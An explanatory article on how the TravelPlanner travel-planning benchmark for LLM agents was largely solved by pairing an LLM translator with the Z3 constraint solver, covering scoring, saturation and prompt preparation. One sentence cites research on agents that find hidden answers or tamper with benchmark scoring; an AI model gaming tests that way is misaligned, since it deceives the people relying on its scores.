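# How TravelPlanner and other AI agent benchmarks came to be solved by non-LLM solvers

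## What agent benchmarks measure and how they stop measuring it

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare large language model (LLM) agents. These are programs in which an LLM, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, chooses actions, such as searching for flights or editing a file, to complete a task. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers take a higher score to mean a more capable agent. That inference is in doubt on several benchmarks, because programs that contain no language model, or that use one only to read the request, match or beat the agents. The best-known case is TravelPlanner, a set of travel-planning requests published in February 2024. GPT-4 passed 0.6% of its tasks. Within months, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and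 colleagues, 2024) reported a pass rate above 90%. In that system, an LLM read each request, and a constraint solver, a type of program much older than language models, produced the plan.

### From a task to a score

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, turns that text into actions. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a search for flights from Boston to Denver on 3 May. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer. A benchmark therefore scores the model and the harness together, and the harness can affect the score considerably. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects,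 reports that the same models scored significantly higher in February 2026 after an upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the limits on text length.

Scoring an agent takes more work than marking a multiple-choice exam because the result may be a reservation, a piece of code or a five-day itinerary, and many different results can be right. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The message doesn't prove that the reservation exists, so the scoring program has to look for it in the airline's database.

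Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions for trusting such a score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent completed the task. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

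### Saturation

Saturation is the state in which a benchmark's scores no longer separate better systems from worse ones on the ability its designers meant to test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure it from a leaderboard. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, the amount of difference that chance alone would tend to produce:

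R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of tasks. Dividing by √n instead of the usual n keeps a few very large test sets from dominating the comparison. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, the best model passes 94% and the fifth-best passes 90%. The standard error is about 0.068, R is 0.59 and the index is 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold that Akhtar and colleagues use for high saturation. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, 29 were above that threshold.

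The index can also be close to 1 when scores are bunched at the low end, as when five models each pass about 1% of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the benchmark can't distinguish the models even though they still fail almost every task. They reserve "saturation" for benchmarks where the top models also score near the ceiling. In practice they take the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index alone cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation.

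The index also compares language models only with one another. If their scores on a test ranged from 5% to 40%, the index would be close to zero and the test would look healthy, even if a solver not on the leaderboard passed every task.

### Four ways to lose a benchmark

In the best case, a benchmark stops measuring differences between models because they have learned to do its tasks. Scores converge near the top because little is left to get wrong. For this reason, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral and see a problem only where it does not reflect mastery of the task. Developers can still rerun a mastered test on each new version of an agent to check that nothing has broken.

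Leakage occurs when tasks and answers on the public web end up in training data, so that a model can recall a solution instead of working it out. Faulty scoring can reject correct work or accept wrong work. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. It also reported that, of 138 tasks that a model had often failed, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the successor's tasks were also broken.

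Neither problem explains Hao and colleagues' result on TravelPlanner. A constraint solver has no training data for the benchmark to leak into, and their plans met the conditions that the benchmark checks. TravelPlanner was solved because a specialised program could do the hard part of its tasks. Sometimes a much simpler program is enough. Zhu and colleagues found an airline-service benchmark on which an agent that returns nothing passes some of the tasks, though this is also a case of bad task design.

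A benchmark score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*). The paper's concern is agents that find hidden answers or tamper with the scoring, but the condition also applies to programs that get valid results by another method without cheating. How much such a program weakens the score as evidence depends on the claim. A travel company that wants working itineraries has no reason to mind how a program finds them, but the score is weaker evidence for a researcher who wants to know whether an LLM can plan, because a system can pass without the LLM doing any planning.

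### A trip with four possible plans

Solvers do best on constraint satisfaction problems. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan et al., 2025) defines these as problems with a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints, which are yes-or-no rules about one or more variables. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies all the constraints.

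For example, a traveler might have $400 to spend on a return flight and a hotel for a weekend trip. The choice is between an early flight at $220 and a late one at $150, and between the Harbour hotel at $260 for the stay and the Station at $170. The variables are the flight and the hotel, and each has a domain of two values, so there are four combinations to check. The only constraint is that the two prices add up to no more than $400.

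| Flight | Hotel | Total | Within $400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ($220) | Harbour ($260) | $480 | No |
| Early ($220) | Station ($170) | $390 | Yes |
| Late ($150) | Harbour ($260) | $410 | No |
| Late ($150) | Station ($170) | $320 | Yes |

Two plans pass. With a budget of $300, none would, and the table would prove it because it lists every possible plan.

Real trips have the same structure but far more rows. In Hao and colleagues' set-up, a three-day visit to one city requires sixteen choices: two journeys, three attractions, nine meals and two nights' lodging. With ten options for each, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 300 years to check them all.

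A good search program avoids most of that work. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Solving CSPs Using Search*, explains the main trick, which is to drop a partial plan as soon as it breaks a rule, because every plan that extends it will break the rule too. The early flight at $220 alone exceeds a $200 budget, so the program can drop both plans that include it without checking any hotels. In a problem with sixteen choices, one such early failure can rule out billions of combinations.

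A solver, in the sense that matters for these benchmarks, is a program that searches for a solution by a fixed algorithm, without a language model. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist.
- A MILP solver (mixed-integer linear programming) finds the best value of a linear objective, such as the lowest total price, under linear conditions in which some of the variables must be whole numbers.
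- A classical planner starts from a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
- A plain search program tries options in some systematic order and backs up when it hits a dead end, until a candidate passes every check.

On the $400 trip, an SMT solver might return either the $390 plan or the $320 plan, since both satisfy the conditions and the problem doesn't specify a preference between them. For a MILP solver, the programmer would give each flight and hotel a variable that equals 1 if the traveller books it and 0 if not, require exactly one flight and one hotel, and minimize the total cost. The solver would return the late flight and the Station, at $320. With the budget at $300, both solvers would report that no plan exists.

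That last ability is one reason Hao and colleagues chose an SMT solver. They used Z3, which is free software from Microsoft Research, and describe it as sound and complete. Any plan it returns meets all the conditions, and it will find a plan if one exists, given enough time. An LLM writing an itinerary word by word can't guarantee either of these. If no plan exists, Z3 can identify the conditions that conflict.

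### Reading and solving

None of these programs can do anything with the sentence "We'd like a weekend away and have $400 for flights and a hotel." Someone, or some other program, first has to turn it into variables, domains and an inequality. A task of this kind therefore has a reading part, which turns words into conditions, and a solving part, which finds a plan that meets them. A solver can take over only the solving part. (The prices have to come from somewhere too, but looking them up in a database takes no language model once it is clear what to look for.)

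Hao and colleagues built their system on this division. They argue that LLMs are good at parsing what people write and poor at rigorous work with many constraints, while solvers are the reverse. A neuro-symbolic system combines the two by having an LLM translate the request into formal conditions and a solver or search program make the plan. Researchers have also paired LLMs with classical planners in this way. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) lists half a dozen papers in which an LLM translates a description into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual input format for such planners.

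The solver's guarantee covers only the conditions it receives. The request above begins with "we", so the trip needs two seats. Two late flights cost $300, the Station brings the total to $470, and no plan fits the budget. If the translation misses the "we", the solver receives the four-row table and correctly returns a $320 plan for one person, and nothing in the process flags the error.

Amonkar and colleagues asked six LLMs to write programs for scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles, then examined a sample of the failures by hand. Most failures came from constraints that the model had stated wrongly, including 95% of those for Qwen3. One program, for example, treated the start of a time slot as its end. In at least 15 of 24 pairings of a model with a dataset, the LLM did better when it answered directly than when it wrote a program to find the answer, and on trip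 planning direct answers were consistently better.

This seems to conflict with a pass rate above 90% on TravelPlanner. The difference is probably due partly to how much help the models received. Amonkar and colleagues gave their models a minimal instruction and one example that showed only the format. Hao and colleagues wrote out in advance, for three sample requests, how each type of TravelPlanner condition becomes solver code, so people had already done much of the interpretation before the LLM saw a test question.

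In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that standard planning benchmarks often describe problems in sentences that correspond one-to-one with lines of PDDL, so translating them is little more than transcription. They suspect that the success of LLM translators is therefore overstated. To test this, they rewrote four standard planning domains so that a short, natural description stands for a very large formal one. LLMs that had to write out the whole translation sometimes struggled as the problems grew. LLMs did better when they instead wrote a short program to generate the formal description.

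## TravelPlanner: the tasks, the scoring and the first results

In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether LLM agents could plan in the kinds of settings people do, with many conditions to meet at once and most of the information still to be found. They chose travel because it involves many interdependent decisions, yet most people can plan a trip given enough time and the right tools. They wrote that planning tasks this complex were "out of the reach of prior AI agents". Each request in the benchmark is close to a formal description because it began as a short list of fields, which GPT-4 then wrote out in English.

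### From a form to a request

To make each query, Xie and colleagues picked a departure city, a destination and dates at random. A three-day trip covers one named city. A five-day trip covers two cities in a named state and a seven-day trip covers three, and the agent has to choose the cities. The researchers then added a party size, a budget and up to three further conditions, and had GPT-4 turn these details into a request.

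The instructions to GPT-4 included sample conversions of fields into requests. In one, the fields specify a departure from Omaha, two cities in Colorado, 14 to 18 March 2022, seven people, a budget of $35,300 and a room rule about pets. The matching request is for a five-day itinerary for a group of seven, and it says the lodging must be pet-friendly "since we're bringing our pets". The request is worded naturally but adds no conditions to the fields, so a program that recovers the fields has recovered the whole problem. *ChinaTravel*, a later benchmark, criticises template queries like these for their fixed menus of constraints.

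Queries are easy, medium or hard, depending on their conditions. An easy query has one traveller and only a budget. A medium query has two to eight travellers and adds one condition on cuisine, room type or room rules. A hard query adds three conditions, which may include a ban on flying or driving. The three trip lengths and three difficulty levels make nine groups of queries. The training set has 45 queries with worked plans, the validation set has 180, and the test set has 1,000, of which 348 are easy, 333 medium and 319 hard.

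Twenty graduate students wrote a plan for each of the 1,225 queries, taking about 12 minutes per plan. A plan counted only if it passed every check in the scoring script. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because their original budgets might have been generous enough to make the task easy. Every query therefore has at least one valid plan, and a complete solver such as Z3 should find one for each query if it receives the right conditions.

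### Four million records

The agent looks up travel information with six search tools, which cover 312 cities, 3,827,361 flights, 17,603 driving routes, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 places to stay.

Xie and colleagues took the raw data from public sources and altered it so that a model could not answer from memory. They set each flight's price by multiplying its distance by a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. They randomly assigned restaurants from the listings site Zomato and lodgings from Airbnb to American cities, and gave them random cuisines and house rules. As a result, one of the students' plans puts five people in Grand Junction, Colorado, in a flat called "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side". The shuffling also makes an experienced traveller's knowledge nearly useless, because no one can guess which town is cheap or where to find Italian food. The task therefore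 consists of looking things up and combining them.

### The thirteen constraints

A hard constraint is a condition stated in the request. A commonsense constraint is one a sensible plan must meet even though the request doesn't mention it.

| Constraint | Kind | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | Commonsense | Use only flights, hotels and other items that exist in the database |
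| Complete information | Commonsense | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's lodging |
| Within current city | Commonsense | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
| Reasonable city route | Commonsense | Move between cities in a sensible way |
| Diverse restaurants | Commonsense | Never repeat a restaurant |
| Diverse attractions | Commonsense | Never repeat an attraction |
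| Non-conflicting transportation | Commonsense | Avoid clashes such as driving one's own car and also flying |
| Minimum nights stay | Commonsense | Stay at least as long as each lodging requires |
| Budget | Hard | Keep the total cost within the stated amount |
| Room rule | Hard | Choose lodging that allows pets, smoking, parties, visitors or children under 10, as requested |
| Room type | Hard | Book an entire, private or shared room, or avoid shared rooms, as requested |
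| Cuisine | Hard | Include the requested cuisines |
| Transportation | Hard | Avoid flights or self-driving, as requested |

Xie and colleagues also describe environment constraints, such as a city pair with no flights on the chosen day, but don't score them separately. An agent that handles such a constraint badly tends to invent a flight or leave out the journey, and so fails one of the first two checks in the table.

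### Scoring one trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an easy query that shows how the scoring works. One person wants to travel from St. Petersburg to Appleton, Wisconsin, from 19 to 21 March 2022 on a budget of $1,200. The agent finds no driving route. There is one flight out, at $542, and one back, at $332. Appleton has 14 places to stay, 36 restaurants and 20 attractions.

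The agent's plan takes both flights and books two nights at $64 each. On the full day in Appleton it lists two attractions and three restaurants, at $15, $15 and $13. The total is $1,045:

542 + 332 + (2 × 64) + 15 + 15 + 13 = 1,045

The delivery rate is the share of queries for which the agent produces any plan. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the agent had 30 steps to do so. GPT-4-Turbo then converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, and a script checks it. The script doesn't compare the plan with the student's, because many plans can be right. Nine checks apply to the Appleton trip (the eight commonsense constraints and the budget), and this plan passes all of them.

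If the agent had booked dinner at the same $15 restaurant as lunch, the cost would have risen by $2, still well within the budget, and the plan would have broken only the rule against repeated restaurants.

Three more measures separate the two plans. The micro pass rate pools the individual checks: it divides the number of checks passed by the number that apply, across all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that pass every check of one kind, commonsense or hard. The final pass rate is the share that pass every check of both kinds. If the test set consisted of these two plans, the scores would be:

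| Measure | Original plan | Repeated restaurant | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Delivered | Delivered | 100% |
| Commonsense micro | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 93.8% |
| Commonsense macro | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Hard micro | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Hard macro | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| Final pass rate | Pass | Fail | 50% |

The altered plan meets eight of its nine constraints, or 89%, but counts as a failure in the final pass rate. Hard queries are more difficult to pass because twelve checks apply. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would pass all twelve only 28% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so 7% of the time.

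The checks are strict, but they omit some things a traveller would care about. In this plan, the flight to Appleton leaves at 22:51 and lands after midnight, and the flight home leaves at 07:19 on the last morning. The plan still passes because none of the thirteen constraints concerns the time of day.

The query also involves only a small part of the database, 72 records in all: two flights and Appleton's lodgings, restaurants and attractions. A plan for this trip needs one lodging, three different restaurants and two attractions, which gives about 114 million combinations. A computer checking a million per second could try them all in two minutes. Longer trips have far more combinations, so a solver's ability to discard partial plans matters for them.

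### Two modes

In two-stage mode, the agent gets the request and the tools and must gather the data itself. Xie and colleagues ran this mode with ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. The agent saves its findings in a notebook, and the final planning step can use only the request and the notebook. A run stops early after three failed attempts in a row, or if the agent repeats an action three times, according to the project page of the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that created the benchmark.

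In sole-planning mode, the model doesn't have to search for data. The researchers take the destination cities from the student's plan and put the relevant flights, lodgings, restaurants and attractions into the prompt. The model still has to read the request and produce an itinerary that meets the constraints, so this mode comes closer to testing planning alone.

### GPT-4's results

Xie and colleagues tested five models in two-stage mode. GPT-4-Turbo passed six of the 1,000 test queries, and the other four models passed none. When it was given the data, GPT-4-Turbo passed 44.

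| System (test set, %) | Delivery | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, two-stage | 91.8 | 57.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, two-stage | 93.1 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini Pro, sole-planning | 93.7 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | 100 | 80.6 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
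| Greedy search (no LLM) | 100 | 72.0 | 0 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 0 |

Two years later, Wu and colleagues reported that Kimi-K2.5, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still scored below 15%, although models trained specifically for the task did much better.

GPT-4-Turbo's sole-planning scores show the same effect as the Appleton example. The model passed 80.6% of the commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. If the checks were independent and the model passed each one 80.6% of the time, about 18% of its plans would pass all eight, so the low macro rate is roughly what one would expect.

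Many of the two-stage failures began before any planning. For a seven-day trip, the students' plans drew on four flight searches on average, while GPT-4-Turbo's notebook held 0.8 flight entries. Sometimes the agent searched the wrong year. The database covers 2022, but for a trip from Syracuse to Georgia the agent kept searching for flights in 2023, found none, and finally submitted a plan with flight F1234567, which doesn't exist. Only about a third of GPT-4-Turbo's two-stage plans used only information from the database. When the model was given the data, that share rose to between 71% and 79%, depending on difficulty.

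Supplying the data helped much less with meeting the budget and the minimum-stay rule. In sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo met the budget in 37% of easy queries and 25% of hard ones. It met the minimum-stay rule in only 29% to 37% of plans, which alone keeps the final pass rate low. Xie and colleagues call these global constraints because an agent can't settle them one choice at a time. To choose a hotel, it has to know what the flights cost and whether the hotel's minimum stay fits the whole route.

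In one sole-planning run, the agent used Reflexion, a method in which the model comments on its own failed attempts and tries again, to plan a trip from Detroit to San Diego on $3,000. It calculated that its plan cost $3,247, then swapped one lunch and one breakfast for cheaper ones, which brought the total to $3,216. It never changed the flights or the hotel, which made up most of the cost, and submitted the plan, reasoning that a small overrun might be acceptable. Reflexion didn't help GPT-4-Turbo overall. The model passed 3.3% of validation queries with it, against 4.4% when it simply wrote a plan.

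Xie and colleagues trace these failures to the way LLMs generate text piece by piece, without working through several possible futures. They recommend strategies such as backtracking (going back to change an earlier choice) and heuristics that look ahead. Ordinary search programs have done both for decades. Xie and colleagues did not test Tree of Thoughts, an LLM method that explores several branches of a solution, because they judged it too expensive on problems this complex.

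### The greedy search

The paper includes one planner without an LLM, to show how traditional rule-based methods perform. It is a greedy search, which takes the option that looks best at each step and never reconsiders. It chooses the cheapest of flight, taxi and self-driving for each journey, the restaurant with the lowest average cost, and the cheapest lodging. It chooses attractions at random. For trips with several cities, it takes destinations from the top of the city search results.

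The greedy search baseline produced a plan for every query, but none passed. It met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of test queries, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo. Most of greedy search's successes on these constraints were probably on easy queries, which make up 34.8% of the test set and have no hard constraint except the budget. A program that always buys the cheapest option will usually stay within a budget.

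The program's macro pass rate on the commonsense constraints was zero. Xie and colleagues don't report which constraints it broke, but its rule of picking the cheapest restaurant could alone account for the result. If followed literally, that rule picks the same restaurant whenever the program plans two meals in one city. The program also ignores minimum stays, and it could easily have the traveler drive out and fly back.

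The program could not avoid these mistakes because it did not encode the constraints. It aimed for low cost, which happened to help with one of the thirteen. Changing the rule to "the cheapest restaurant not yet used" would have removed the repeats. A constraint solver would also have gone back to change the flights or the hotel if the total was too high. The greedy search's score of zero is therefore no evidence of how a constraint solver would do. Xie and colleagues didn't test one, and Hao and colleagues' system, which used one, passed more than 90%.

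The claim that earlier AI could not do such tasks is true of reading the requests. But the only evidence that older methods could not find a plan once the request was understood came from the greedy search, and that evidence was weak.

Xie and colleagues built the benchmark to test language agents, so the rules of the *TravelPlanner Leaderboard* forbid entrants to convert the test queries into structured formats such as JSON "for optimization". Entrants also may not write hints about the commonsense constraints into prompts by hand, or use other human strategies tailored to this benchmark, on the grounds that such methods don't generalise. Read strictly, the ban on structured formats covers any system in which an LLM translates the request for a solver, and the ban on hints covers hand-written code for the eight commonsense constraints. The organisers can disqualify such a system, but its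 plans still have to pass the same thirteen checks.

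## The SMT system that passed over 90% of TravelPlanner

Hao and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted the first version of their paper in April 2024, two months after TravelPlanner appeared. They used the Z3 solver, whereas the only older method in the original experiments was greedy search. In their system, an LLM reads each request and writes a Python program that encodes the problem for Z3.

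### From a request to a program

In the first of two stages, the LLM writes in English the steps for encoding the request, under nine headings: destination cities, departure dates, transportation methods, flights, driving, restaurants, attractions, accommodation and budget. For a couple who don't want to fly, one step under "transportation methods" is to rule out flights for both journeys.

In the second stage, the LLM turns these steps into Python, one heading at a time. The prompt for each heading contains sample steps and the code that carries them out, and the LLM writes similar code for the new steps. The combined program looks up the travel data, passes the variables and conditions to Z3 and runs the solver. The system therefore collects its own data, as an agent must in TravelPlanner's two-stage mode, but its task is easier than an agent's because the sample code already shows which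 searches to run and in what order.

A three-day request names its destination city. For longer trips, the program gets a list of cities in the state and tries the possible combinations in turn, creating a new solver for each. A state with ten cities has 90 ordered pairs for a five-day trip and 720 ordered triples for a seven-day trip.

The program represents each restaurant, attraction and lodging by its position in the search results. If a city has 40 restaurants, the variable for the first day's lunch must be a whole number from 0 to 39, so the solver can't choose a restaurant that doesn't exist.

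### Encoding a three-day trip

One sample request in the prompts is for a three-day trip for two people from Fort Lauderdale to Milwaukee, from 8 to 10 March 2022, on a budget of $1,100. The travellers want American and Chinese food and private rooms, and they don't want to fly.

A full encoding of this trip that follows the sample steps has 38 variables. The simplified version below covers the dates, transport, lodging and budget, and treats meals as a fixed cost of $300. The driving distance of 2,300 km, the flight price and the lodgings are illustrative. The road travel formulas come from Hao and colleagues' sample code. Driving costs $0.05 per kilometre for each car of up to five people, and a taxi costs $1 per kilometre for up to four, so each journey costs $115 by car or $2,300 by taxi. A flight costs $250 per person, or $500 for the couple.

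| Lodging | Price per room per night | Room type | Sleeps | Minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | Private | 2 | 3 nights |
| 1 | $75 | Entire home | 2 | 1 night |
| 2 | $150 | Private | 1 | 1 night |
| 3 | $200 | Private | 2 | 2 nights |

The variables and conditions are:

- **Dates.** d₁ and d₂ are the days of the outward and return journeys, counting the first day as 0. The conditions are d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 2.
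- **Transport.** Each journey has three yes-or-no variables, F for flight, C for car and T for taxi, which gives F₁, C₁ and T₁ on the way out and F₂, C₂ and T₂ on the way back. Exactly one of each three is true. F₁ and F₂ are false, because the couple won't fly. If the trip includes a flight or a taxi, C₁ and C₂ are both false, because a traveller who drives out in their own car has to drive it home.
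- **Lodging.** h is the number of the lodging, from 0 to 3. It must offer private rooms, and its minimum stay must be no more than d₂ − d₁ nights.
- **Budget.** Counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the total must satisfy

500(F₁ + F₂) + 115(C₁ + C₂) + 2,300(T₁ + T₂) + (d₂ − d₁) × rooms(h) × price(h) + 300 ≤ 1,100

Here rooms(h) is the number of rooms two people need at lodging h. Without the conditions, the variables allow 3 × 3 × 2⁶ × 4 = 2,304 combinations.

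An SMT solver alternates between choosing truth values for the yes-or-no variables and checking whether the arithmetic still works. It starts with the values that the conditions already determine. The dates fix the stay at two nights. Flights are ruled out, so each journey is by car or taxi, and both journeys must use the same one.

Now the solver has to guess. If it tries a taxi on the way out, the couple must also take a taxi home, and the two rides cost $4,600, which is over the budget even before lodging and meals. Z3 records that T₁ can't be true, so it never tries a taxi with any of the four lodgings. The couple must drive both ways, which costs $230.

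Lodging 0 is ruled out because it requires three nights, and lodging 1 because it is an entire home. At lodging 2 each room sleeps one, so the couple would need two rooms, which would cost $600 for two nights and bring the trip to $1,130. Lodging 3 costs $400 and brings the total to $930. Z3 returns the values d₁ = 0, d₂ = 2, C₁ and C₂ true, and h = 3, and the program turns them back into an itinerary. Z3 would reach the same plan whatever order it tried the choices in, because no other combination meets every condition. The greedy search would have picked lodging 0, the cheapest, and broken the minimum-stay rule.

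The full encoding treats meals and attractions in the same way. Each of the nine meals has a variable for its restaurant, and no two meals in the same city may have the same value, so up to 36 pairs must differ. For each requested cuisine, the program counts the meals at restaurants that serve it and requires at least one. Other conditions determine which city each meal can be in, based on the traveller's arrival time. Breakfast must be in the city they are leaving if they arrive after 10:00, and in the new city if they arrive before 5:00. Between those times, it can be in either city. A seven-day trip to three cities, with four requested cuisines, has 86 variables.

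### When no plan fits

If the couple's budget were $900, no combination would work. The program labels each condition it passes to Z3, so the solver can return the labels of a set of conditions that can't all hold. Here the set would have to include the budget, the private rooms and the minimum stay, among others, because dropping any one of these three would make a plan possible. Without the private-room condition, for instance, the couple could take the entire home and spend $680 in all. The set wouldn't need the ban on flights, because flying would cost $1,000 and so exceed the budget.

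Hao and colleagues use these labels to repair impossible requests. The LLM reads the labels, looks up more information and suggests a change, such as a higher budget or another destination. If the user agrees, the LLM edits the program and runs the solver again. TravelPlanner's queries all have a valid plan, so the researchers altered 12 to make them impossible. They also wrote UnsatChristmas, a dataset of 39 impossible requests for international trips. Simulated users either accepted every suggestion or refused any that affected one fixed preference.

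The system reached a workable plan within 20 suggestions in 91.7% of cases on the altered TravelPlanner queries and 81.6% on UnsatChristmas, averaged across user types. When the LLM had to give all its suggestions at once, with no solver to check them, it succeeded in about 25% of cases on each set.

### Scores and running time

The version of the paper published at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025 gives a headline pass rate of 93.9% on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test queries, with Claude 3 Opus as the LLM. Hao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and Mistral Large, as well as the variant used in the first version of the paper, in which the LLM first fills in a JSON form with the details of the request and then writes the steps from the form.

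| LLM | Steps written from the request | Steps written from a JSON form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% (validation), 93.9% (test) | 98.3% (validation) |
| GPT-4 | 90.2% (test) | 98.9% (validation), 97.0% (test) |
| Mistral Large | about 67% | 84.4% (validation) |

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed only 10.0% of TravelPlanner when planning alone, even with all the necessary data in its prompt. GPT-4-Turbo had passed 4.4% under the same conditions.

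Z3 does the solving in every row, but in the first column the system scores more than 20 percentage points lower with a weaker LLM, because that LLM writes worse programs. The form raised GPT-4's test score by 6.8 points with the same solver, so the translation probably caused at least that many of its failures.

The system is also less likely than an agent to return a wrong plan. When it fails, it usually returns no plan, so the traveller at least knows to try something else. In the JSON variant with GPT-4, it delivered plans for 97.2% of the 1,000 test queries, and 97.0% of the queries got a plan that passed every check, so about two of the roughly 972 plans were wrong. GPT-4-Turbo working alone delivered a plan for every query, but 956 of them were wrong. Even with Mistral Large, where the JSON variant produced plans for only 153 of the 180 validation queries, just one of those plans failed.

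Hao and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 minutes, and the 1.3% of queries that reached that limit got no plan. In the JSON variant with GPT-4, the whole process took an average of 246 seconds per query, of which Z3 took 38. Much of the rest was presumably spent waiting for the LLM to write code. Graduate students had needed about 12 minutes per plan, and Xie and colleagues' language agents took one or two minutes.

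Searches take longest when a query has many possible combinations but few valid plans. TravelPlanner's tight budgets make such queries more common. Hao and colleagues suggest trying the more promising options first, which might shorten the search.

### What the solver, the LLM and the researchers each did

Only the planning in this system was non-LLM. Z3 chose every journey, meal, attraction and lodging, while the LLM did all the reading and wrote the program.

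However, the requests were unusually easy to read because each began as a short list of fields. The JSON variant recovers that list, using nearly the same field names as Xie and colleagues.

The fields also offer few choices. Apart from the budget, the options are five room rules, four room types, seven cuisines and two restrictions on transport, 18 in all. The three sample requests in Hao and colleagues' prompts cover all three trip lengths and 14 of these options, leaving out only smoking, visitors, shared rooms and French food. For most test queries, then, the prompts already included examples of how to encode every kind of condition, and the LLM mainly had to change the names, dates and numbers.

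In the JSON variant, Mistral Large still misinterpreted requests for "no shared room", which appeared in neither the training queries nor the prompt. It treated "no shared room" as a kind of room that every lodging had to offer, when it should have excluded lodgings with shared rooms, so the solver searched for something that didn't exist. This mistake accounted for about half of the model's failures.

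The later prompts include this case. Their seven-day sample is a trip to Colorado from TravelPlanner's training set, but the prompt changes the request from entire rooms to no shared rooms and adds a need for lodgings that accept young children. The benchmark's paper lists all the room types, so Hao and colleagues could have added the case without looking at which queries had failed. Either way, a short public list made it possible to prepare for nearly everything a request could contain.

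People also wrote the common sense into the sample code, which handles all eight commonsense constraints, some through explicit conditions and the rest through how it sets up the variables. Xie and colleagues meant these constraints to show whether an agent would respect them without being told. An LLM could copy the code for a new city without understanding why a traveller might not want the same dinner twice, so the pass rate can't show whether the models would have thought of these rules themselves.

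Hao and colleagues also used the training queries to adjust the prompts for each model. In the JSON variant, Claude 3 sometimes interpreted "children under 10" as a request for lodgings that ban young children, when the phrase meant that the group was bringing some. They added one sentence to the prompt to correct this. Mistral Large needed several more code samples and an instruction not to write loops. The researchers call this preparation a limitation of the system, since designing an encoding from scratch takes care and a lot of time.

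### Prompt engineering or a general method?

Given all this help, one could object that the researchers solved TravelPlanner themselves and wrote the solution into the prompts, leaving the LLM to supply only the details. If so, the system might fail if the prompts or the problems changed. Hao and colleagues ran three kinds of test that bear on this.

They first paraphrased the prompts, and the system still passed 86.7% of queries. This moderate drop suggests that the results don't depend on one particular wording. But the paraphrasing made only light changes, such as replacing "run" with "execute" and "set" with "define", and kept the three sample trips and the order of the steps. The prompts evidently don't have to be perfect, since in both versions the sample steps for a trip on 3–7 March search for cities on 16–18 March. The test doesn't show how well the system would handle travellers'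 requests phrased in less predictable ways.

The researchers next tried constraints that TravelPlanner doesn't include. Requests in UnsatChristmas can specify non-stop flights, particular airlines or certain categories of attraction. The researchers added a short description of the new fields to the prompt but no new worked examples. For a request that included gardens and museums, the LLM wrote steps to go through the chosen attractions and check that both categories appeared. For non-stop travel, it wrote a step requiring every flight to be non-stop.

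This is better evidence that the LLM could do more than copy, but the description spelled out much of what the LLM would otherwise have had to interpret. For example, it specified that the airline rule applies to every flight, while one attraction is enough to satisfy a category. The new trips were also simpler in some ways, since all transport was by air and the prompt fixed the price of every meal and night's lodging.

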